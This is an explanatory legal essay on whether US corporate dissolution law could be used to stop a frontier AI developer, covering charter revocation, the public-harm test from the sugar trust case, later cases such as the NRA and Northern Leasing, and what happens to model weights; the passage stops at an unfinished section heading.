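# Withdrawing a frontier AI developer's right to operate: what US corporate dissolution law predicts

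## What it means to withdraw a company's authority to operate

A US corporation exists because a state granted it a charter, which makes the company a single legal person that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. The state can later ask a court to revoke that charter. Lawyers sometimes call revocation the "corporate death penalty", and Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a teaching note for law students, describes it as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes.

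In 2026 members of Congress proposed several bills that would let officials block or suspend a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Suspending a model is different from dissolving the company that developed it, though both might be described as shutting an AI company down. The difference matters if the worry is the model and not the company.

So what would a state or federal authority be taking away from an AI developer it wanted to stop? There are four candidates.

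The charter is the most drastic, since without it there is no company. Only the state that granted it can seek to end it.

A corporation may also need to register in states other than the one where it was formed. A Delaware corporation that wants to do business in New York, for example, generally has to register there as a "foreign" corporation, meaning one formed outside the state. Under a provision that appears in Justia's *Actions or Special Proceedings by Attorney-General* (2017), New York's attorney general can sue to stop anyone from exercising corporate rights there that the state has not granted. A company that loses such a suit still exists and can operate everywhere else. Losing would probably inconvenience a developer that serves its customers over the internet from data centers in other states, rather than put it out of business.

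A licence is permission that the law requires before anyone carries on an activity such as banking. The agency that issued it can usually suspend it (stop the activity for a time or until the company meets conditions) or revoke it permanently. Either way, the company still exists and can do anything else that doesn't need a licence.

Permission to release a single model is narrower still. An official who refuses it stops one product, but the developer keeps its staff, computers and other models.

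| What the authority withdraws | Who can withdraw it | Usual procedure | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | A court in the chartering state, at the attorney general's request | Complaint, judgment, winding up | The company, though its assets can pass to a buyer |
| Registration as an out-of-state corporation | The state where the company registered | Lawsuit or administrative notice | The company's business in that state |
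| Licence for an activity | The agency that issued it | Notice and a hearing, sometimes after an emergency order | The activity, for that company |
| Permission to release one model | Whichever official a statute names | Review before release, or an order afterwards | The product |

### How a state dissolves a corporation

Delaware is the natural example because OpenAI and many other large companies are chartered there. The Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* governs dissolution.

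Under section 284, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, can revoke a charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of corporate powers, but only if the attorney general asks it to. An injured customer or a worried researcher cannot start a case under that section and can only try to persuade the attorney general to do so. New York's grounds are more detailed. According to the New York State Senate's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*, the attorney general may sue to dissolve a corporation that obtained its charter by fraud, exceeded its legal authority, ran its business in a "persistently fraudulent or illegal manner", or abused its powers contrary to public policy. Courts have also asked for evidence that the misconduct injures or threatens the public, which is much harder to prove than that the company broke a rule.

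A complaint then begins the lawsuit. A judge decides the case in Delaware, but in New York the parties have a right to a jury, according to FindLaw's *Attorney-general's action for judicial dissolution*. The company keeps operating while the case is pending unless the court issues an injunction.

That gap could matter a lot for an AI developer. Section 271 of the Delaware Code lets a corporation sell all or substantially all of its assets if its board approves and the holders of a majority of its voting stock agree at a meeting called on at least 20 days' notice. A developer that saw a judgment coming could therefore try to move its models to a new owner first. Chancery can forbid the transfer, but the attorney general would need to ask early.

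If the state wins, the court revokes the charter and an official files the decree with Delaware's Secretary of State, who notes it on the company's certificate of incorporation. Under Section 278, the dissolved company continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court orders it, so that it can wind up its affairs by bringing and defending lawsuits, selling its property, paying its debts and distributing what remains to its stockholders. If a lawsuit begins before the three years end, the company continues to exist, for that suit only, until the parties have carried out the final judgment.

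The company may not continue its old business in those years. In a 1980 opinion reproduced by Justia, the Court of Chancery said that a dissolved company called Citadel could do only what was necessary to conclude its affairs, including suing people.

The court can leave the winding up to the directors or appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of the property and settles the accounts. When the state has forced the dissolution, section 284 lets the court appoint trustees or receivers directly. A receiver may also be needed after winding up ends. In the Krafft-Murphy litigation, over asbestos claims against a long-dissolved company, the Delaware court held that the corporation can no longer act for itself at that point. According to the National Law Review, a court-appointed receiver then has to deal with any remaining property or lawsuits.

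Older cases call the state's action a *quo warranto* proceeding (Latin for "by what right"). The state demanded that a body show its authority for the corporate powers it was using, and a body that could not do so lost them. Delaware keeps this form of action for at least one situation. If a corporation disobeys a peremptory writ of mandamus (a court's command to perform a legal duty) for 30 days, an interested party can file a statement with the attorney general, who must then proceed against the corporation, according to Justia's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023). This rule suggests that the state would have a much simpler case against a developer that openly defied a court for a month than against one whose model merely looked dangerous.

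### Companies that lose their charters over unpaid fees

Most companies that lose their charters have failed to pay the annual taxes or file the annual reports that states require. The state's filing office can then end or void the charter, typically without a trial. This is called administrative dissolution, and it routinely happens to shell companies and abandoned start-ups.

Delaware can also go to court over unpaid franchise tax, the yearly charge for holding a charter. Once the tax is three months overdue, the attorney general can apply, on five days' notice, for an injunction to stop the company doing business (Justia, *Injunction against exercise of franchise or transacting business*, 2012). After a year, the attorney general can ask for a receiver (Justia, *Further remedy in Court of Chancery; appointment of receiver or trustee*, 2012). The company can often recover its charter by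 paying what it owes.

Lapsed charters are evidence of missed payments rather than misconduct, so counting them doesn't show that states regularly close down harmful businesses. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue also seems very unlikely to forget its franchise tax, so this route is close to irrelevant for frontier AI.

### Where the model weights go

As property, an AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files, enough suitable computers and people with the necessary expertise can run the model.

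Ending a company is a poor substitute for stopping a model, mainly because the company can still sell the model's weights. Dissolution would interrupt the developer's own service, since a company that is winding up may not carry on its business, and would stop it from training anything new. But the Delaware Code expressly allows a dissolved corporation to "dispose of and convey" its property, and the weights may well be the most valuable thing it owns. A buyer with its own valid charter could have the same model back in service within weeks, perhaps with some of the same engineers.

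The incentives in a winding up also favor a sale. The dissolved company must pay its creditors before its stockholders, and it must also make provision for claims that are likely to arise later, in some circumstances up to ten years after dissolution. Stockholders receive what is left. All of these people benefit if the weights sell for a high price, and none of them gains anything if the weights are deleted.

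The court might be able to order the weights destroyed or forbid their sale. Section 284 allows "just and equitable" orders about a dissolved company's affairs and assets, which looks broad enough to cover conditions on who may buy a dangerous model. However, the same sentence directs the court's attention to the rights of stockholders and creditors. An attorney general mainly concerned with the model would do better to seek an order about the model from the start. If the developer has already published the weights, no order against the company will retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

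The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a law on frontier models, will require large developers to file a disclosure statement and to renew it whenever ownership of a model is transferred. The renewal rule suggests the drafters expected the seller's duties to follow the model, but the act's definitions do not clearly ensure this. The act defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to, and a large one as having more than $500 million in annual revenue. A buyer that had never trained a frontier model, or one with less revenue, might therefore fall outside most of the duties that bound the seller.

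### Which state could dissolve which developer

OpenAI's position is the best documented. OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation since 2015, controls a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) created in its 2025 restructuring. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were Delaware corporations as of 2025. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, moved its charter from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Because companies can move, an attorney general would need to check the register before drafting a complaint. Delaware has a separate provision for cancelling limited liability companies, such as Alphabet's subsidiary Google.

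These group structures complicate dissolution because a state that wanted to end OpenAI would have to choose which entity to dissolve. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained in return for not objecting to the restructuring. The nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Dissolving the nonprofit would therefore abolish the body with the clearest internal power to stop a model, while the company that runs the models would survive.

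Jennings did not sue anyone to secure this power to halt releases, but it is a private power, held by an OpenAI committee. The commitments as listed give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes, but no vote on releases.

### Whether any US law requires a licence

As of December 2026, no US statute in force appears to require a developer to hold a general licence before it trains or releases an AI model, so officials have no such licence to revoke.

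New York comes closest to requiring a licence to operate. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But to meet this condition, the developer only has to identify itself, its major owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The state does not judge whether the model is safe enough. For failures such as not reporting a serious incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is a small sum for a company over the revenue threshold.

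The law's final version was signed in March, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the January starting date. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that Attorney General Letitia James had set up a dedicated enforcement team. Her office can also sue to dissolve a New York corporation. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and also relies on disclosure, while Illinois's SB 315 starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

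At the federal level, President Trump's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and an article in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The safety commitments that six companies made at the White House in September did not create one either, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the result as self-regulation. Mandatory federal licensing has only been proposed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count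 three serious federal proposals as of December 4 that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which includes a full licensing regime.

In practice, however, the government has already gone further than the statutes. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, and two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, with the government deciding which models may be released and when. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC in July that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases, but two sources in the same story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026),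 described the administration choosing who gets access.

The critics seem to be right about how developers now behave. The rules themselves are harder to determine, because the administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers. A developer that released a frontier model today without asking anyone would not violate any general licensing statute, but after June it could hardly be surprised if the Commerce Department issued an order.

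## The legal test for dissolving a company at the state's request

The statutes that let a state dissolve a company are short and, read alone, seem to give the attorney general broad power. Judges have supplied most of the limits. New York's highest court set the most important one in an 1890 case about a sugar refinery, and that ruling largely settled whether a state has to wait until the public suffers harm.

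### What the statutes require

New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, as published by the State Senate, repeats almost word for word the grounds already described for business corporations, including persistently illegal business and abuse of powers. Neither law mentions harm to the public or anyone else. On the text alone, an attorney general who can prove a long run of violations seems to have a complete case. A case based on a single terrible act is harder to make, because one act is not persistent and the state would probably have to call it an abuse of corporate powers.

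The attorney general can also ask for less than dissolution. If a company has exceeded its powers, the state may sue either to dissolve it or to restrain it from the unauthorized business, according to Justia's copy of the 2017 code.

Delaware gives even less guidance. Section 284 of the Delaware Code leaves the court to decide what counts as abuse or misuse of corporate powers, and clarifies only that the attorney general cannot sue over nonuse in a company's first two years. A limited liability company (LLC) has a certificate of formation instead of a corporate charter, and under section 18-112 of the state's LLC Act, the Court of Chancery can cancel that certificate for abuse or misuse, also at the attorney general's request. In 2018, the court canceled the certificates of the companies behind Backpage, a classified advertising site which, according to Open Casebook, had repeatedly advertised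 prostitution and child exploitation.

California's section 1801 is narrower and more lenient. The attorney general can sue to dissolve a corporation that has seriously violated the statutes regulating corporations, fraudulently abused its powers, broken a law that carries forfeiture of the charter as a penalty, or failed to pay its franchise tax for five years. A breach of an ordinary safety law would not obviously fit any of these grounds.

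California's attorney general must also give a company 30 days' written notice before suing if the company could correct the fault by amending its articles or taking other corporate action. The suit cannot go ahead if the company starts the correction within those 30 days and completes it. Even if the suit succeeds, the court can order partial relief instead of dissolution. The section covers only corporations chartered in California, which excludes the Delaware companies that develop many of the frontier models, wherever their offices are.

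### The refinery that joined the sugar trust

In 1887 the owners of most US sugar refineries put them under the control of a single board through a trust, an arrangement in which trustees hold property for the benefit of others. Any refinery that was still a partnership first became a corporation. The stockholders of each corporation then handed their shares to the board's eleven trustees in exchange for certificates, worth up to $50 million in total. The board controlled who served as a director of each refinery, collected all the profits and paid dividends from the common pool. Barrett, the trial judge, observed in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1889) that the deed ended with a promise of strict secrecy and that only five comparable refineries in the country remained outside the trust.

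In April 1887, the North River company's stockholders voted unanimously to join the trust, and its secretary signed the deed in September. In early November the stockholders resolved that they had never agreed to join. Three weeks later they sold all their stock for $325,000 to John Searles, who sat on the trust's board. Searles exchanged the stock for $700,000 of trust certificates, less a 15% share that the combination kept, became North River's president and closed the refinery. The board still paid a dividend on those certificates from the profits of the refineries that were running.

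When New York sued to dissolve North River, the company argued that it had done nothing as a corporation. It said its stockholders had exercised their right to sell their shares, and the new owners had run the business as they chose.

In *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co* (1890), Finch, writing for a unanimous Court of Appeals, did not believe there had been a real sale, because the sellers had created the buyer, dictated the price and taken payment in pieces of their own property. He also reasoned that anything every stockholder and officer takes part in is the company's conduct, even if the directors pass no formal resolution. The directors could have refused to register the transfer of the shares, but they recognized it and let the trust choose their successors.

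The state has to show that the company itself did wrong, and showing that someone at the company did wrong may not be enough. This part of the opinion gets less attention than the part about public harm, but it matters for any later case.

### Whether a threat to the public is enough

Finch described dissolution as "corporate death" and said that the state must show grave cause for it. Under his test, the state had to show that the answer to two questions was yes: "has the defendant corporation exceeded its powers?" and "does that excess or abuse threaten or harm the public welfare?"

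He also stated the rule more fully, in words later courts still quote. The state must prove "some sin against the law of its being", which roughly means a breach of the terms on which the company holds its charter. The breach must be one that "has produced or tends to produce injury to the public". It must also be serious, not merely technical, and "such as to harm or menace the public welfare".

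A threat of harm is enough, so a state does not have to wait for the harm to occur. Each time Finch stated the test, he offered the threat as an alternative to actual harm, probably deliberately.

The state must still wait until the company has abused its powers, because "tends to produce" describes the likely consequences of an abuse already committed. Nothing in the opinion would let a court dissolve a company that has so far kept within its powers on the ground that it is likely to do something terrible later.

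The court required little proof of a threat. Finch argued from where the arrangement would lead, with almost no measurement of damage, and made no finding that sugar had become more expensive. He reasoned that states grant charters for the public's benefit, so a company that gives up its independence defeats the purpose of the grant. He added that the combination could grow without limit outside the state's supervision, and that it had issued stock worth about double the value of the underlying property. He conceded that a sufficiently rich individual could lawfully have bought every refinery, but reasoned that the state only tolerates such purchases, whereas here it would be creating the corporations that made the combination easy.

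The North River case supports early action less strongly than the opinion's wording suggests. The trust had been running for nearly three years by the time of the judgment, and North River had already stopped refining, which Finch said had reduced the supply of sugar. Because the court could see the trust in operation, it did not have to estimate the probability of an event that had never happened, or decide how likely a very large harm must be before it counts as a menace. The opinion gives no figure or formula for either.

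Barrett had gone further at trial. He quoted a treatise under which the state need not prove actual injury if the act was by its nature "calculated to produce injury". He also cited, as a general rule, that a company accepts its charter on condition that it will not become "dangerous or hazardous to the safety of the State". Read literally, this second rule would make danger itself a breach, even without an earlier wrong. It is the most useful sentence in the litigation for someone who wants to act before harm occurs, but Finch did not repeat it, and New York judges follow the Court of Appeals' version. Finch also declined to approve or disapprove Barrett's long discussion of monopoly, because the breach of corporate duty was enough to decide the case.

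Dissolution made little difference to the sugar business. Ingraham recorded in *Gray v. De Castro* in 1889 that a receiver had begun work under the trial judgment while the appeal was pending. But the combination's owners regrouped in New Jersey, and by 1895 the American Sugar Refining Company, incorporated there, controlled a large majority of sugar refineries, according to Fuller in *United States v E. C. Knight*.

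### Delaware's few cases

The leading Delaware example is a 1928 case about a social club. Decimo Club, Inc. obtained a charter in 1926 as a nonprofit that would provide reading rooms and good fellowship. It grew to more than 60,000 members. Its founder, Monjar, at first kept all of each $20 initiation fee and ran a discount purchasing company that charged the members monthly. The members removed him in October 1927, and a new board made him hand over the purchasing company's stock.

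The new board then designed a more elaborate arrangement, in which each member paid $5 a month to a trust. The trust spent $2 of this on the club and invested $3 in a for-profit company called Decimo Industries. Dividends would go to the members, who held trust certificates, so on paper the club earned nothing. But when the trust ended, within fifty years, all its property would pass to the club.

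The Court of Chancery called the scheme a subterfuge and revoked the charter. Making money had become one of the club's chief purposes, which is a misuse of a nonprofit's corporate powers. The club's lawyers cited the North River opinion to show how reluctant courts are to dissolve a corporation, but the court answered that it would not hesitate in a clear case. It did not separately ask whether the public had suffered or was likely to, or consider whether ordering the club to drop the investment scheme would have been enough.

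Two features of the case favor an attorney general who wants to act early. First, the club argued that its plan was not yet in operation because it had not transferred some of the assets, but the court was satisfied that the trust was collecting money and enrolling members. Second, the court relied heavily on what would happen when the trust ended, possibly decades later. It could do so because the trust deed specified what would happen then, whereas most predictions about a company's conduct rest on weaker evidence.

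Delaware's attorneys general have used section 284 and its predecessor against other small organizations. In *Young v. National Ass'n for Advance. of White People*, Marvel (1954) dealt with a suit against a nonprofit less than a year after it obtained its charter. According to Seitz, the head of the Court of Chancery, the attorney general in *Craven v. Fifth Ward Republican Club* (1958) wanted to revoke a political club's charter and apparently also to stop its officers from running the club, on the ground that they were creating a public nuisance. These suits are evidence of how broadly attorneys general have read the statute, but they are much weaker evidence of what the court will grant.

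On paper, a Delaware attorney general might win without proving any threat to the public, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on this. Decimo Club's activities contradicted the purposes in its certificate, which made the abuse unusually easy to identify. A for-profit corporation with broadly drafted purposes offers no such contradiction. Open Casebook repeats the maxim that Delaware does not charter lawbreakers, but a judge asked to dissolve a major employer would almost certainly want to hear about harm to the public, whether or not the statute requires it.

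### Why New York could not dissolve the NRA

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights organization, has its headquarters in Virginia but has held a New York charter since 1871. Because of that charter, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, could sue to dissolve it, and she did so in August 2020. She also sued four current and former officers, including Wayne LaPierre, who had run the organization since the early 1990s.

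*People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association* (Cohen, 2022) recounts James's allegations against LaPierre. They include more than $1 million of private flights on which LaPierre was not a passenger. A private jet allegedly picked up his niece's husband so that he could babysit during a convention, and a second flight, costing about $15,000, took him home. LaPierre also allegedly arranged a generous post-retirement contract for himself, paid insiders millions for "consulting" without the board's approval, and punished board members who asked questions.

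In January 2021 the NRA tried to escape the case by filing for bankruptcy in Texas, while announcing that its finances were the strongest in years and that it was "dumping New York". After a twelve-day trial, the bankruptcy court dismissed the petition, finding that the NRA had filed it to gain an unfair advantage against James.

Cohen, the judge in the New York case, dismissed the dissolution claims on March 2, 2022, before any trial. At that stage a judge must assume that everything the plaintiff alleges is true, so the ruling means that James would not have been entitled to dissolution even if she had proved every flight and contract she alleged.

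#### Private harm and public harm

Cohen applied the 1890 test and a 1994 appellate decision, *Oliver Schools*, which restated the test as "a grave, substantial and continuing abuse, involving a public rather than a private right". He found that the main victims of the alleged looting were the NRA and its members and donors. James had not alleged that the misconduct benefited the NRA, that the NRA existed mainly to carry out the misconduct, or that the NRA could not pursue its lawful mission after the officers left. She also cited no earlier case in which New York had sought dissolution in similar circumstances.

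Cohen contrasted the NRA with companies that had deceived large numbers of customers, and with organizations that were shams or existed mainly as a cover for illegal acts. Wrongdoing was more or less the business of those organizations, whereas the wrongdoers at the NRA, by James's own account, were stealing from it.

James's best argument rested on the words of the statute. The legislature had listed the grounds on which an attorney general may seek to dissolve a charity that breaks the law, and the alleged conduct fell within them. None of those grounds mentions public injury, so on this argument a court should not add it as a requirement.

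Cohen agreed that James was entitled to seek dissolution, but he held that a court may not apply a "hair-trigger standard" in deciding whether to grant it. Breaking the law may be necessary for dissolution, but it is not sufficient. He based the court's discretion to refuse on section 1109 of the Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, under which "the interest of the public is of paramount importance" when the attorney general brings the case. He read this as confirming more than a century of decisions that looked for public harm.

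That seems to be a correct reading of the precedents, though section 1109 fits it less well than Cohen suggests. A judge could read the section's wording to mean that dissolution is proper whenever the public would be better off without the organization, regardless of who the victims were.

Finch said of disputes over private rights, "When these are adjusted all mischief ends and all harm is averted." This suggests that an injury is public when settling accounts between the parties would leave people outside the dispute still hurt or in danger. That is a better guide than the number of people harmed. The NRA has millions of members, far more people than most consumer frauds reach, but LaPierre could repay the NRA, and the members would then be roughly where they should have been. Physical danger to strangers would presumably qualify easily as a public injury.

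#### Milder remedies and the members' speech

Cohen called dissolution "the last option, not the first" and gave considerable weight to the other relief James had requested. She wanted the officers to repay the money, lose their positions and be permanently barred from New York charities. If those orders would solve the problem, dissolution would only add harm to the members.

A company that reforms itself may also avoid dissolution under section 1114 of the nonprofit law, which Cohen quoted in passing. That section allows a dissolution case to end at any stage once it becomes clear that the cause "no longer exists". This is looser than California's 30-day notice but has a similar effect, because it rewards a defendant for fixing problems during the lawsuit.

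Cohen's last consideration was free speech, because dissolving the NRA, an advocacy group, could at least indirectly burden its members' rights to speak and associate. James had not based her case on the group's views, and Cohen remarked that his opinion would have been shorter if she had. He treated the First Amendment as one factor in his discretion, not as a bar to dissolving an advocacy group. He borrowed from speech cases the idea that a remedy should be no broader than the problem, and dissolving the whole organization over its executives' expenses would have been much broader.

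It is hard to tell how much this factor affected the ruling, because Cohen had already found that James failed to allege public harm. The claim would probably have failed even if the NRA had been an ordinary business. New York's Supreme Court is a trial court, so his ruling does not bind other judges. But it is the fullest modern account of the test, and most of it comes from appellate decisions that carry authority in New York.

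The rest of the case went ahead, and the milder remedies achieved much of what Cohen expected. In February 2024 a jury found LaPierre liable for misspending the NRA's money and ordered him to repay more than $4 million. It also found that the NRA had mismanaged its charitable assets and filed false reports with the state. That July, Cohen barred LaPierre from paid work at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor. The jury's verdict came about three and a half years after James sued, although these claims were supposed to be easier than the claims for dissolution.

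### The elements of the test

The list below follows New York law, which is the most developed. The last two elements are considerations that guide the judge's discretion, so very strong evidence of public harm might make up for some weakness in them. A Delaware case might require less, since the Court of Chancery dissolved Decimo Club without discussing public injury or milder remedies.

1. The company's conduct falls within a ground in the statute, such as persistent illegality or abuse of corporate powers. *Looks back:* the conduct must already have happened.
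2. The wrong is the corporation's own, and not just that of managers who were stealing from it. *Looks back.*
3. The abuse is serious and continuing. *Looks back,* and up to the present, since a company that has stopped may be able to have the case dropped.
4. The abuse has injured the public or tends to do so. *Can look forward:* a threat is enough, provided that it comes from the abuse already proved.
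5. A less intrusive remedy, such as an injunction, repayment or the removal of officers, would not deal with the problem. *Looks forward:* the judge has to predict how the company would behave under such an order.
6. Dissolution would serve the public interest overall, after the judge has considered the company's lawful activities and any effect on its members' speech. *Looks forward.*

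## What courts did when states sought to close an organisation

Finch's test leaves judges a lot of discretion. The table shows how they have used that discretion in eight prominent or instructive proceedings. These are not a random sample, so the proportions mean little.

| Organization | Size | Alleged wrong | Harm before the state sued? | Did it fight closure? | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
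| Standard Oil of Ohio | $3.5 million of stock; part of a national trust | Giving the trust control of the company | Long-running monopoly, but no proof of higher prices | Yes | About 2 years, to 1892 | Kept its charter; had to leave the trust |
| International Workers Order (New York) | 137,425 members; $6.7 million in assets | Running an insurer for the Communist Party | Charter breaches, but no loss of members' money | Yes | Nearly 3 years, to 1953 | Liquidated |
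| Oliver Schools (New York) | Four business schools, already shut | Keeping student loan refunds | Yes | Yes | 4 years to the order in 1993, then an appeal | Dissolved |
| Tobacco Institute and Council for Tobacco Research | Two nonprofits funded by cigarette makers | Misleading the public about smoking | Yes, over four decades | No, they settled | Under a year, in 1998 | Dissolved by agreement |
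| Trump Foundation (New York) | Under $2 million; no employees | Self-dealing and helping a political campaign | Yes | No | 6 months, in 2018 | Dissolved by agreement |
| Northern Leasing (New York) | Over 30,000 collection lawsuits since 2010 | Fraudulent equipment leases | Yes, and still continuing | Yes | 4 years to the order in 2020, then an appeal | Dissolved |
| Trump Organization (New York) | Large property group | Inflating asset values for lenders and insurers | Yes, though lenders got their money back | Yes | 1 year to the order in 2023 | Judge withdrew the order in 2024 |
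| Annunciation House (Texas) | Several migrant shelters | Illegally harboring migrants | Disputed | Yes | 15 months just to settle whether the state could sue | No ruling on closure as of May 2025 |

### Standard Oil kept its charter

The 1892 Ohio case sometimes appears among examples of charter forfeiture, but the court did not dissolve the company.

The facts of *State v. Standard Oil Co.* were close to those of the sugar trust case. Stockholders had transferred 34,993 of Standard Oil of Ohio's 35,000 shares to nine trustees, who could elect the company's directors and could choose themselves. Attorney General David Watson asked the Ohio Supreme Court to declare the company's charter forfeited. The company replied, as North River had, that only its stockholders had acted. Judge Minshall rejected that defense for much the same reasons as Judge Finch.

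The state then lost its main request because it had sued too late. An Ohio statute allowed only five years to sue for forfeiture, and the trust agreement dated from 1882. The state argued that it had not known about the agreement until late 1889, but the court held that the five-year limit still applied. A separate provision allowed up to twenty years to challenge a company's use of a power. The court therefore let Standard Oil go on refining and selling oil, but took away its power to make and perform the trust agreement and warned it not to pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote.

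The trust began to wind up its affairs after the decision, according to evidence in the 1893 Ohio case *McDonald v. Haggerty*. But Ida Tarbell called the result an "apparent dissolution" in her history of the company, reproduced in The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*. The federal government later argued that the same people had kept control throughout.

Minshall conceded that the trust might have made oil better and cheaper. He thought this was irrelevant, since monopolies usually have the opposite effect and the law should be based on "not what may, but what usually happens". So the state did not need to prove that consumers had lost anything. As in the sugar case, though, the unlawful arrangement was already in operation.

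### Businesses that cheated their customers

Oliver Schools ran four business schools in New York, and most of its students paid with loans. If a student withdrew, the school had 30 days to refund part of the loan to the lender. Oliver's overdue refunds grew from about $414,000 in January 1987 to almost $739,000 in February 1989, because it was using the money to solve its own cash problems. For two years it promised the state's loan agency that it would stop.

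The agency eventually suspended Oliver from the student loan programs, which led Oliver to close all four schools. "Only then did the Attorney-General seek dissolution," Wesley wrote for the appeals court that affirmed the order in 1994. The dissolution case took another four years. During that time, the court appointed a receiver to save the company's assets, but Oliver and its former lawyers frustrated the attempt.

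Oliver argued that regulators had tolerated late refunds. Wesley found no support for this in the record, and added that accepting the argument would bar dissolution whenever a state had first tried a milder remedy. An attorney general can therefore try a milder remedy without giving up the option of dissolution, and if that remedy fails, the case for dissolution may well be stronger.

Northern Leasing Systems was still in business. It leased credit card machines to small businesses such as florists and hair salons, through salespeople who hid the terms and sometimes, according to the state, forged signatures. Customers typically had to pay for 48 months, with no right to cancel, for equipment worth a few hundred dollars. When they stopped paying, Northern Leasing and its affiliates sued them in New York City, although more than 95% of them lived outside the state. Webber (2021), in *Matter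 of People v Northern Leasing Sys., Inc*, cites the state's count of more than 30,000 lawsuits and 19,000 default judgments since 2010. The city's civil court had to create a separate calendar for the lawsuits.

New York had already tried an injunction before seeking dissolution. A case over unauthorized withdrawals from the bank accounts of nearly 110,000 former customers ended in 2013 with a consent order that forbade further fraud. The attorney general sued again in April 2016 and eventually collected sworn statements from 873 people. The trial court ordered dissolution in May 2020 without a trial, and Webber's court affirmed the following February.

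Webber's opinion is mostly about whether the state had proved fraud, and does not discuss Finch's test. It is good evidence that a court will dissolve an operating company for a massive fraud that an injunction has failed to stop, but much weaker evidence of where the public-harm threshold lies.

The same order barred an affiliate, Lease Finance Group, from leasing equipment or collecting on leases, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter of Amici Curiae, Handoush v. Lease Fin. Group, LLC* (2020). Even so, James had to return to court to stop attempts to enforce leases that the first judge had rescinded, according to a later order from the New York State Courts. Without the bar on the affiliate, dissolving Northern Leasing would probably have achieved very little.

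### Organizations that agreed to close

In 1954 tobacco manufacturers, growers and warehousemen set up a committee to fund research on smoking and handle the related publicity. According to SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*, they found it hard to do both in one organization, and by 1958 they had divided the work. The Tobacco Institute took over public relations, and the Council for Tobacco Research funded the research.

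In 1998, New York attorney general Dennis Vacco went to court to dissolve the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, arguing that they were sham nonprofits that served the tobacco industry. That November, the large cigarette companies settled with most of the states for $206 billion. The *Master Settlement Agreement* has a clause dissolving both organizations and a third, the Center for Indoor Air Research.

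Tobacco is the largest industry in which states have forced anything to close, but nobody dissolved a cigarette company. The manufacturers let three organisations that made no cigarettes close, and went on selling their products. They may not have needed those organisations much by then. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) alleged in a filing that the companies had continued to fund "special projects" after they stopped using the Council for Tobacco Research to do so.

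The Trump Foundation, Donald Trump's charity, was also easy to give up. It had no staff, its board had not met since 1999, and Trump had announced in December 2016 that he would close it. The attorney general's office would not let him do so during its investigation. Attorney General Barbara Underwood sued in June 2018, alleging that the foundation had paid his businesses' legal obligations and let his 2016 presidential campaign direct its grants. The two sides agreed in December 2018 to dissolve it under court supervision and give its remaining money to charities. A judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million in damages.

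This is a poor example of a state forcing an organization to close, because the state kept it from closing for two years. The lawsuit added control over where the money went.

### The Trump Organization's business certificates

James had a much larger target in September 2022, when she sued Trump, two of his sons and the companies that make up the Trump Organization. She alleged that they had inflated the value of their properties for years to get better terms from banks and insurers.

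A year later, before the main trial began, Justice Arthur Engoron found them liable for fraud. He ordered the companies' business certificates cancelled and told the parties to propose receivers to manage the companies' dissolution. The certificates were filings under section 130 of New York's General Business Law, which covers businesses operating under an assumed name. They were not corporate charters, and it was never clear exactly what cancelling them would do to companies that owned buildings and employed people.

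An appeals judge suspended the cancellation ten days later. In February 2024, after the trial, Engoron withdrew it. He decided that an independent monitor and a compliance director made it unnecessary, and imposed a penalty of about $355 million plus interest instead. He left open whether to restructure or dissolve individual companies later.

In August 2025 the appeals court threw out the penalty, which had grown to around half a billion dollars, as an excessive fine, but left the other restrictions in place. James appealed the loss of the money to the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court. That appeal is unlikely to revive the cancellation order, which the trial judge had already abandoned.

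This is the closest any state has come in recent decades to closing a large, famous business. The judge had already found persistent fraud, but he still preferred supervision when he had to decide what should happen to the companies.

### Size and consent

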